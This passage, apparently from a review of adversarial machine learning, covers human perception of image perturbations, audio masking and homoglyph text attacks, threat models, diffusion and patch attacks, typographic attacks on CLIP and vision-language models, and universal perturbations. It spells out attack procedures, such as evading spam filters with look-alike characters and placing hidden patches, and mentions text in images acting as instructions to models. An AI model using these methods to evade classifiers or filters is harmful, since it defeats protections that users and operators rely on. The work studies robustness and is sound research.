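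Two larger tests of whole-image perturbations asked about single images and reached very different rates at the same budget.

| | Redgrave and Czajka (2025) | Zhao and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 330 people, recruited online | 10 groups |
| Pictures | Birds, each in five versions | General photographs from an attack competition |
| Altered images per test | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
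| Models used to make them | ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 | Four CLIP encoders |
| Spotted at 4/255 | Most | – |
| Spotted at 8/255 | Over 80% | 27.4% |
| Spotted at 16/255 | – | 42% |

These rates mean little without the share of clean images that people wrongly call altered. A participant who calls everything altered spots every perturbation but can't tell the images apart. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people wrongly flagged 2% of clean images in the 16/255 test and 6.9% in the 8/255 test. Psychologists often combine the two rates into one measure of sensitivity:

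$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of altered images that people flag, and F is the share of clean ones they flag. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means people can't tell altered images from clean ones. d′ is about 1.85 for 16/255 and about 0.88 for 8/255.

By this measure, participants were better at spotting altered images than the 42% suggests. They missed so many partly because they were reluctant to call an image altered. Under the same model, a person with a d′ of 1.85 who was equally willing to make either kind of mistake would classify about 82% of the images correctly. At 8/255, the figure would be 67%.

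Redgrave and Czajka show how often participants flagged clean images only as a point on a chart. If participants flagged 5% of clean images, spotting 80% of the altered ones would mean a d′ of about 2.5. If they flagged 40%, it would mean about 1.1. The rate was probably low, because participants almost always missed changes of 1/255. If they had been calling most images altered, they would have flagged more of those too.

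False alarms therefore explain some of the difference between 80% and 27.4%, but probably not all of it. The instructions may explain more, because Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants a clean image and one altered by 8/255, so people knew what to look for. Each picture then appeared in five versions, so an attentive participant could compare them from memory. "Altered" was also the right answer for 40 of the 50 images.

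The images also differed. Photographs of birds often have smooth backgrounds, where noise stands out. Zhao and colleagues' method also doesn't change every value by the full amount allowed. At a limit of 16/255, the root-mean-square change was 0.044 per value, about 70% of the maximum. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Another result suggests that the picture and the noise pattern matter. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), whose method adds noise to photographs to stop image generators from learning a person's face, participants did no better than chance at spotting changes at 4/255, whereas most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted changes of that size.

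### One budget, several patterns

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, compared different attacks at the same L∞ budget, 0.05. They asked 127 people to rate single images from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered). A scale like this gives more detail than a yes-or-no answer, and *SCOOTER* (2025) uses one to test attacks that no norm limits. The table also shows how well software that examined the images' frequency content detected the same attacks at twice that budget. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

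| Attack | Pattern of the change | Ratings of 0 or 1 | Software detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | Broad, smooth waves | 82.34% | 0.73 |
| ECLIPSE | Blurred noise | 62.55% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | Separate pixel values | 27.23% | 0.63 |
| Square Attack | Stripes and squares | 8.94% | 0.96 |

A budget of 0.05 is therefore a poor guide to whether people will notice. The attack that people noticed least was not the one that best evaded the software, so an attacker who faces both has to satisfy two different limits. Expectations also mattered in the survey. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to every kind of image, including the unaltered ones.

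Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison at 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered, although all were. The norms in the table are averages per pixel value.

| Attack | L1 | L2 | Selected as altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 0.060 | 54% |
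| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 0.036 | 30% |

SSA-CWA made larger changes than AnyAttack by both norms, yet people selected its images far less often. Every participant had to choose exactly half of the images, so the four rates had to average 50% however visible the perturbations were. The percentages therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them.

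### Perturbations that shift human judgement

People may notice a perturbation and still see the same object, or they may miss it and still be slightly influenced by it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations affect the label people give. They point out that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible by definition, nobody could make one for humans, because changing a person's answer means changing what they perceive.

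The researchers couldn't compute gradients through a brain, so they used a transfer attack, designing the images to fool ten image networks and then showing them to people. They added a layer to each network that blurred the image towards the edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a 255-point scale, which was enough to see but too little to change what the object looked like to someone with time to look. The 38 participants saw each image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted their visual processing, and pressed a button to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

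Noise alone could make people less accurate, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation turned upside down. Flipping it keeps the amount and texture of the noise, but the noise no longer lines up with the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on adversarial images than on those with flipped noise. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance.

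The short exposure and the large budget limit what we can conclude from this result. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people unlimited time to sort cats from dogs at a perturbation size of 32/255. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from noise hiding the parts of the picture people need.

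Their main experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and each had almost 400 participants. In one, people saw two versions of the same picture, such as one of an omelette, with no time limit. The researchers had perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People couldn't do well by always choosing the more distorted version, because the right choice depended on the question.

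With perturbations limited to 2/255, people's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to create the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew as the limit was raised, but even at 16/255 they made few errors when asked to label a single altered image.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can guess a machine's mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate the machine's label for many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that the agreement between people and machines was weak and may reflect educated guesses from features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance when its experiments controlled for which images and answer options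 were used. Neither result is very relevant to hidden attacks, because a person can guess the machine's answer without seeing the picture that way.

### Sound and text

For sound recordings, the equivalent of an L∞ budget limits the perturbation's peak amplitude relative to the recording's. A perturbation whose peak is 1% of the recording's is 40 decibels quieter. A hiss at that level may be easy to hear during a pause but inaudible under loud speech, so a single limit for the whole recording is too loose for the pauses or too strict for the speech.

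Attackers can use masking instead. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible while it lasts and for a short time afterwards. A strong tone at 1,000 hertz, for example, hides a weak tone at 1,100 hertz much better than one at 4,000 hertz. The attacker cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and calculates, for each window t and frequency k, the level θ below which listeners won't hear an added sound. The set of allowed perturbations is then

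$$S=\{\delta : P_\delta(t,k)\le\theta_x(t,k)\ \text{for every } t \text{ and } k\}$$

where P is the power of the perturbation. The limit rises and falls with the recording x, so the attacker can add more under loud passages and almost nothing in silence. MP3 compression relies on the same effect to discard sounds that people wouldn't hear, which means that compressing the recording may also remove part of the attack.

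Text doesn't allow small changes of this kind, because a character is either the same or different. But people can still miss a change to text, because software reads the numeric codes of characters, while people see their shapes on the screen. Replacing the Latin "a" in "bank" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it leaves the word's appearance unchanged in most fonts, but the letter's code is different, so a spam filter may no longer recognise the word. A zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen, can have the same effect by splitting the word. Control characters can also make letters appear on the screen in a different order from the one stored in the file.

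For text, the natural budget is the number of characters added or replaced. When a font draws the original and altered versions identically, people can't tell them apart on the screen, even side by side. No pixel budget above zero can guarantee this for a photograph. Text is easier to defend than images, however, because software can delete invisible characters and convert look-alikes to a single form before the text reaches the model. The software has to be selective, since Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep adjacent letters from joining, and many emoji use another to combine several symbols into one.

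## Changes that people can see

A norm budget suits attackers who must hide their changes, but many attackers don't have to. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit instead of by how much they may change an input. Under the first two of their five rules, the attacker can only alter a given input. Under the other three, the attacker can also pick a different input or make one from scratch.

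| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | The given input, with changes that people can't detect | None found |
| Content-preserving | The given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | Any input that seems genuine to people | A voicemail that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
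| Content-constrained | Any input with a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained | Anything | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate has to get past software that looks for copies of the broadcast, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and will accept cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Malware authors have even more freedom, because they can rewrite or encrypt their code without keeping it similar to an earlier version. In the voicemail example, there is little point in disguising the command unless someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

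Each rule is a different choice of S, the set of changes allowed in the attacker's optimisation problem. Only the indistinguishable rule resembles a norm limit. For the content-preserving and non-suspicious rules, nobody has a formula that reliably determines whether a change is in S.

### Whether attackers need to be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed a similar constraint by giving the attacker a random image and allowing only changes with a small norm. In the examples those papers used, the attacker usually had an easier option, such as knocking over a stop sign.

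An attacker who can choose the image can submit unaltered ones until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this easier. Based on the accuracies given earlier for the CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group, an attacker would need about 8 tries on average against the PGD-trained network and about 21 against the ordinary one.

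Many systems have human reviewers, whom a visible change would alert. Hiding the change helps the attacker only if the reviewer looks for signs of tampering without checking the model's answer. A reviewer who checks the answer will catch the error however small the change is. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a licence plate altered so that a traffic camera misreads it. If the wrong driver gets the ticket and contests it, a person will look at the photograph and read the real number.

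Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle change is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. These are good reasons to prefer a subtle attack, but an attacker who can't find an invisible change can still use a visible one. A defence that stops only invisible changes may therefore not stop the attacker.

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied with a case they thought fitted the rule perfectly. A perceptual ad blocker uses a classifier to recognize ads by their appearance, then hides them. It runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and study it in full. The network has to get particular ads past the blocker, can't keep trying new ones until something works, and doesn't want users to notice any change. Tramèr and colleagues fooled seven visual ad detectors with 100% success. In one attack, a user uploaded an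 altered picture to Facebook, which made the blocker hide another user's post.

This is a realistic case of an attacker with a fixed starting point and a strong reason to be subtle. However, visitors to a web page don't see the original ad, so the altered one only has to look normal. That is closer to a content-preserving attack than to one in which the two versions must look identical.

A better argument for norm budgets is that a program can instantly check whether a change is within the budget, and researchers can assume that a small enough change leaves the correct label the same. An attacker under the content-preserving rule can make these small changes too, so a model's accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than its accuracy against an attacker with the same knowledge who must stay within the budget.

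A classifier trained to withstand small changes may do far worse against changes that people can see. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other attacks, but the best defences didn't. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright stroke, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across each digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six queries and with no knowledge of the model.

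### Recolouring and generative models

Unrestricted attacks make large changes that are meant to look natural. One of the simplest, SemanticAdv, represents each pixel by its hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. It shifts the hue and saturation but keeps the value, so shapes stay recognisable. The change can still have a large norm. For example, shifting the hue by a third of the colour wheel turns pure red, (1, 0, 0), into pure green, (0, 1, 0), which is the largest L∞ change possible.

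Other attacks recolour each region separately, because a wall looks plausible in many colours and a person in only a few. Natural Color Fool (NCF) picks colours for each region from a collection of real scenes. cAdv takes colour hints from parts of the image and uses a colourisation network to fill in the rest.

An attacker can also change an image through a generative model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how this works with diffusion models, which learn to produce images by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. The attacker makes a small change to an intermediate, noisy representation of the image, called a latent, and lets the model finish the picture. In simplified form, the attacker solves

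$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f(G(z+\eta)),\,y\big)$$

where z is the latent, η is the change to it, and G is the generative model that turns the latent into an image. The budget limits η but not the change in the pixels. A small η can reshape an object in the background, and because G has learned to produce realistic images, the result tends to look like a different detail instead of noise.

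These attacks differ in how they stay close to the original image. DiffAttack preserves the layout by using the generative model's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to one another. AdvPP searches for images that the classifier strongly assigns to the attacker's label and that a generative model rates as likely versions of the original. ACA searches among the images that the diffusion model can produce and approximates the gradient through the model's many denoising steps.

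### Whether people accept the results as real

*SCOOTER* tested six unrestricted attacks on 346 people who had first passed colour-vision and comprehension tests. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255, so they generally needed changes larger than 4/255. The last column of the table combines eight automatic quality metrics. On each metric, the best attack gets five points and the worst gets none, for a maximum of 40.

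| Attack | Method | Success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 21 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 19 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 31 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 21 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 17 |
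| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 11 |

None of the attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. To establish this, the researchers used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two averages, and if it finds none, the reason may simply be that too few people took part. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the attack. If Δ is the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones, the attack passes only if the data rule out both

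$$\Delta<-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta>0.2$$

at the 5% significance level. The researchers chose the margin of 0.2 by simulating how much the average rating of real photographs varied between samples of participants. For every attack, the data ruled out the possibility that people found the altered images more real by over 0.2, but not the possibility that they found them less real by over 0.2. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a difference. Here, though, even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin.

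NCF fooled the network most often and people least often, while AdvPP did the reverse. The trade-off is less clear for the other attacks. ACA succeeded three times as often as SemanticAdv, with a slightly smaller gap in ratings. AdvPP and ACA also made participants less sure about the real photographs, which received lower ratings than in the other four experiments.

The robust target probably made the attacks more visible than an ordinary network would have. In a much smaller test, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) showed eight people single images and asked whether each was original or modified. They called 57% of DiffAttack's images original, compared with 91.5% of clean images. That is a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2, so people could still tell the two apart to some extent. With so few participants, it's hard to know how much of the difference from *SCOOTER* comes from the target.

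The automatic metrics ranked NCF first, although people found its images the least convincing. Many of these metrics compare the whole set of altered images with the set of real ones. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the average and spread of the features that a neural network computes from each set. It doesn't measure whether a particular photograph has an implausible red patch, and a network that focuses on objects may also give little weight to colour.

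The number of images may also have skewed the ranking. NCF had the best distance, 147, and AdvPP had the worst, 1,865. Each set contained only successful attacks, so NCF had about 2,700 images and AdvPP had 240. A small set covers less of the variety in the real photographs, and Fréchet distances estimated from few images tend to be too high.

The TOPIQ metric, which compares each altered image with its original, agreed better with people's ratings, but the correlation rarely exceeded 0.3. GPT-4o, which rated the images on the same scale as the participants, recognised 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the attacks, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP.

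### Patches that people overlook

An adversarial patch changes only one region, where the attacker can usually alter pixels by any amount. Most patches are conspicuous, but they don't have to be. In the side-by-side test described earlier, people rarely spotted *IAP*'s patches but almost always spotted those made by a version of PGD confined to the patch. This older method could change each pixel value by at most 16/255, while *IAP* had no such limit.

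*IAP* works as follows:

1. Choose the position where the patch will have the most effect for the least visibility.
2. Start with the original pixels there and follow the gradient towards the target label, with a penalty for changes in smooth areas.
3. Scale each pixel's red, green and blue values together, so that the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its base colour.
4. Stop when the model gives the target label 90% confidence, or after 1,000 steps.

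For the first step, the attacker gives each possible position the score

$$\sum_{p}\,J(p)\,\big(\sigma(p)+\lambda\big)$$

where the sum runs over the pixels p that the patch would cover. J(p) measures how much that part of the image contributes to the correct label, σ(p) measures how much neighbouring pixels vary, and λ is a small constant. The best position matters to the model and has enough texture to hide a large change.

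The patches covered 84 by 84 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, or 14% of its area. They made four ImageNet networks label photographs "toaster" at least 99.1% of the time. They also got past six defences against patches, with success rates from 78.6% to 100%. One of those defences, SAC, had stopped at least 88% of the patches from each of the four older methods tested. This version of the attack needs full access to the model and a separate computation for each image, and smaller patches are less effective.

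### Readable text

An attacker can also fool some models by writing a word on a piece of paper. *QuISE* (2026) traces these typographic attacks to 2021 work by Goh and colleagues on CLIP, the image-and-text encoder used in several attacks above. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the possible labels. The encoder partly confuses written words with depicted objects, so the word "taxi" next to a clock moves the picture's embedding towards the label "taxi".

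Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they digitally covered the word with the colour of the note. The models had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

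| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The CLIP model in the table chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. The three LLaVA models use this CLIP model to encode images, yet the largest does much better. Its encoder must therefore pass on enough information to identify the object, and the larger language model makes better use of it. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures may not apply to current models.

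Typographic attacks need no gradients or queries, and adding the same words digitally had a similar effect. People can easily see the writing but may not recognize it as an attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes SceneTAP, a method that makes the text even less suspicious by using a language model to choose words that suit the scene and put them where they look natural. Text in an image can also act as an instruction to the model, which is a different problem from making the model mislabel the image.

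Conversely, people can read text that models miss. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contained two overlapping messages, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten participants, working in pairs on separate parts of the collection, read both messages correctly in 96% of the images. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly read the outlined message, but none read the shaded one in more than 1% of the images, even when the prompt explained how to look for it.

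When the researchers shrank the images from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, the outlines disappeared, and the models read the shaded message at least 93.7% of the time. The models could therefore read the shading when there was nothing sharper in the image. This suggests that a service could catch such messages by also giving the model a small copy of each image, though the study covered only one style of lettering.

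### Images that mean nothing to people

Under the unconstrained rule, the input doesn't have to show anything at all. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced patterns that people couldn't recognise but that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. They used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with random images and keep, for each label, the image that gets the highest confidence for it.
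2. Pick one of the kept images and change it at random.
3. Show the new image to the network. If it beats the current best image for any label, replace that image.
4. Repeat for thousands of generations.

This procedure uses only the network's confidence scores, so it also works as a black-box attack. Against a network trained on handwritten digits, it produced images resembling television static in fewer than 50 generations, and the network labelled them as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

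Static worked less well on AlexNet, which has 1,000 labels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the labels was 21.59%, although 45 labels reached at least 99%. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by evolving a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, a method that favours symmetry and repetition. The median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

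These patterns often contain a fragment of the object. The one labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one labelled "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The evolutionary process only had to produce features that distinguish one label from the others, not a whole object. Some patterns also fooled a second network with near certainty, while others worked only on the network that had guided their evolution.

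Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this in a network that classifies handwritten digits by adding a "fooling image" label and retraining the network with these patterns as examples. The retrained network learned to recognise the old patterns, but the researchers could still evolve new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

### Large changes that the model ignores

Most attacks change the model's answer while people's answer stays the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the opposite: changes that make an image unrecognisable to people while the model keeps its original label. The usual budget becomes a minimum:

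$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\ge\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x')=y$$

The attacker lowers the loss on the original label instead of raising it. Whenever the image x′ comes within ε of the original, the attacker moves it back out to distance ε.

Whether the result is an adversarial example depends on what counts as the correct answer. If the original label is still correct, the model hasn't made an error. If the image no longer shows anything, the model's confidence should be low, but it is nearly 100%.

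Borji tested this on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16 in L2 length, or about 74 brightness steps per value. The ResNet-18 under attack still assigned the original label every time. In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on clean images to 8% at the largest distance, where participants chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Random noise of the same length made the images just as hard for people to recognise, so the unusual result is the model's confidence in the original label.

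Because the network was so certain, detectors that look for low confidence flagged none of the images. A detector that measures how far the network's internal features are from those of ordinary images flagged all of them. But when Borji added this distance to the attacker's loss, the detector flagged none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Adversarial training didn't help either, since a network trained this way kept 45% accuracy under PGD but still gave every one of these images its original label.

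The images are specific to the model they were made on, especially when the pictures are complex. A second network kept the original label for about 97% of altered handwritten digits, 36% of altered CIFAR-10 images and 10% of altered ImageNet photographs.

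## One perturbation that works on many inputs

Most of the small-change attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker does the computation once and adds the same pattern to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for large image networks. They call a perturbation v universal for a classifier f if

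$$\lVert v\rVert_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here ξ is the budget, and δ, which elsewhere stands for the perturbation, is the largest share of inputs whose label may stay the same. If δ is 0.2, v has to change the label of at least 80% of inputs. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate. It includes every changed label, even on images the network had already misclassified.

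### Two ways to compute it

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the perturbation one image at a time:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Take an image x and check whether v already changes its label. If it does, move on to the next image.
3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push that takes x + v across a boundary.
4. Add that push to v and project the result back into the budget.
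5. Keep going through the set until v fools the desired share of it.

Several passes are necessary because the update for one image, or the projection, can undo the effect on an earlier one. The resulting perturbation also depends on the order of the images. Five random orders produced five nearly orthogonal perturbations, with pairwise cosines of at most 0.1. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) uses nearly the same loop against a network intrusion detector, but replaces DeepFool with a fixed-length gradient step.

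A simpler method is to run PGD with the gradient averaged over a batch of B inputs:

$$v\leftarrow\Pi_\xi\Big(v+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_v L\big(f(x_i+v),y_i\big)\Big)\Big)$$

*CIVA* (2026) describes this method for attacking agents that act on camera images. The attacker trains a single perturbation v on stored observations and then adds it to every frame.

The first method skips images that v already fools, while the averaged gradient includes them, so a few images with very large losses can dominate an update. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) therefore cap each image's contribution with a constant like κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Their untargeted version fooled VGG-16 on 94.3% of images with a budget of 10/255, compared with 78.3% for the original algorithm.

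### Fooling rates

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per label, and tested it on 50,000 other images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the L∞ budget was 10 and the L2 budget was 2,000, which is about 4% of an average image's L2 norm and equivalent to changing every pixel value by about five brightness steps. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest fooling rates when they applied each L∞ perturbation to the other five networks.

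| Network | L2 budget | L∞ budget | Same L∞ perturbation on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The perturbations had almost the same fooling rates on new images as on the training images, so they didn't overfit. Even a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per label, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Random perturbations with an L2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images.

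### Shared directions

Geometrically, the shortest way to move an image across the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. One perturbation can work on many images if these perpendicular directions, called normals, are similar.

Suppose three inputs are points on a plane, each at distance 1 from its own straight boundary. The shortest way across is in the direction (1, 0) for input A, (0.8, 0.6) for B and (0.8, −0.6) for C. The algorithm starts with A and sets v to (1, 0). This v takes B only 0.8 of the way, so the algorithm adds a push of 0.2 in B's direction, which makes v (1.16, 0.12). The new v takes C 0.856 of the way, so the algorithm adds a push of 0.144 in C's direction, which makes v about (1.28, 0.03). This final v takes all three inputs across and is only 28% longer than the perturbation each would need alone.

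The same v moves an input whose boundary lies in the direction (−1, 0) further from that boundary. A linear classifier with two equally common labels always has this problem, because half of the inputs must move in one direction to cross the boundary and half in the opposite direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that a single v can then fool only half of the inputs, although v fools one half and −v fools the other. The problem is less serious with 1,000 labels, because a perturbation that pushes every image towards one label fails mainly on the few that already have it.

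Real images have far more dimensions. If the normals were unrelated, they would be almost perpendicular in such a space, and a push that fools the classifier on one image would have almost no effect on another. The 2016 paper tested whether they are unrelated. The researchers computed the smallest perturbation for many images, scaled each to length 1 and measured how they were spread across directions. Most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 most important directions fooled 38% of images that had not been used to find those directions, nearly four times the rate for an ordinary random vector. The paper's full algorithm does much better because it also chooses the best direction within such a subspace.

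The later analysis turned this into a theorem. If the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace and the boundaries are flat, there is a v that, when added or subtracted, fools the network on all but a share δ of the inputs. This v is at most √(em)/δ times as long as a typical per-image perturbation. For m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 82 times. But the normals of deep networks usually span more dimensions than there are labels. With m above 1,000 and the same δ, the bound exceeds 260 times, while the perturbations in the experiments were only about 40 times as long as the per-image ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that flat boundaries explain only part of the effect.

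Curvature can explain more of it. Imagine an input at distance 1 from a boundary that forms a circle of radius 5 around it. A sideways step, at right angles to the shortest way out, reaches the circle after

$$\sqrt{5^2-4^2}=3$$

units. If the boundary were flat, no sideways step would ever reach it. Two images with unrelated normals can therefore share a sideways direction in which both boundaries curve towards them, and both v and −v will work. The 2017 analysis found such shared directions in deep networks and showed that random combinations of them act as universal perturbations. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, reports that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in these directions. It also warns that curved boundaries aren't easier to attack in general, because what matters is how far away the boundary is.

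### The perturbation as a feature

Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that universal perturbations work because they contain strong features of their own, and the network treats the photograph underneath as background noise.

To test this, they gave the network VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded its raw scores for all 1,000 labels for each. They then measured how well the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part. They had first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. When the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's scores 96% of the time.

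When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, the network's scores for the sum followed its scores for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the scores for the original image was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the image, but less strongly. With a perturbation made for one image, the scores for the sum correlated more with those for the image than with those for the perturbation. That perturbation acted like noise on its own and worked only when added to the image it was made for.

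If photographs are only background, it shouldn't matter much which ones the attacker trains on. Zhang and colleagues made targeted universal perturbations for ImageNet networks from unrelated collections of photographs, and they worked almost as well as perturbations made from ImageNet. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the backgrounds need some of the structure of real photographs.

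Other results fit this explanation. Untargeted universal perturbations move most images to a few dominant labels, even though they aren't optimized toward any particular label. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found that an undefended ImageNet network gave nearly all the altered images the same wrong label. The attack in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) made a network label the pixels of every picture as if it showed one chosen scene, and parts of the perturbation resembled that scene.

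In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) cut 80-by-80-pixel pieces out of universal perturbations and tested each piece alone. The most effective pieces were those in which people could most easily recognise the target, such as a bird or a cat's head. The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them across the image, while the effect of per-image perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

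But universal perturbations carry less of the information that networks use to classify ordinary images than per-image perturbations do. Park and colleagues gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation towards that label and trained a new network on the result, so that only the perturbations reliably linked images to labels. On unaltered test images from ten classes, a network trained with per-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, while one trained with universal perturbations reached only 23.2%. Accuracy fell as each perturbation was shared by more images, from 57.4% with 8 images per perturbation to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. A perturbation that has to work on many images seems to keep a few bold patterns and lose the subtle ones.

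The geometric and feature explanations are compatible. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, computed the most strongly curved shared directions for each label and moved images along them. The score for that label rose steadily, almost regardless of the starting image. In one example, faint diamond-shaped stripes made a network label a deer "frog". Such a direction is both a property of the boundaries and a feature the network uses to recognise frogs. They also found that suppressing the network's response to these directions makes it more robust but less accurate, as expected if the network depends on them.

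### Generators, missing data and chosen classes

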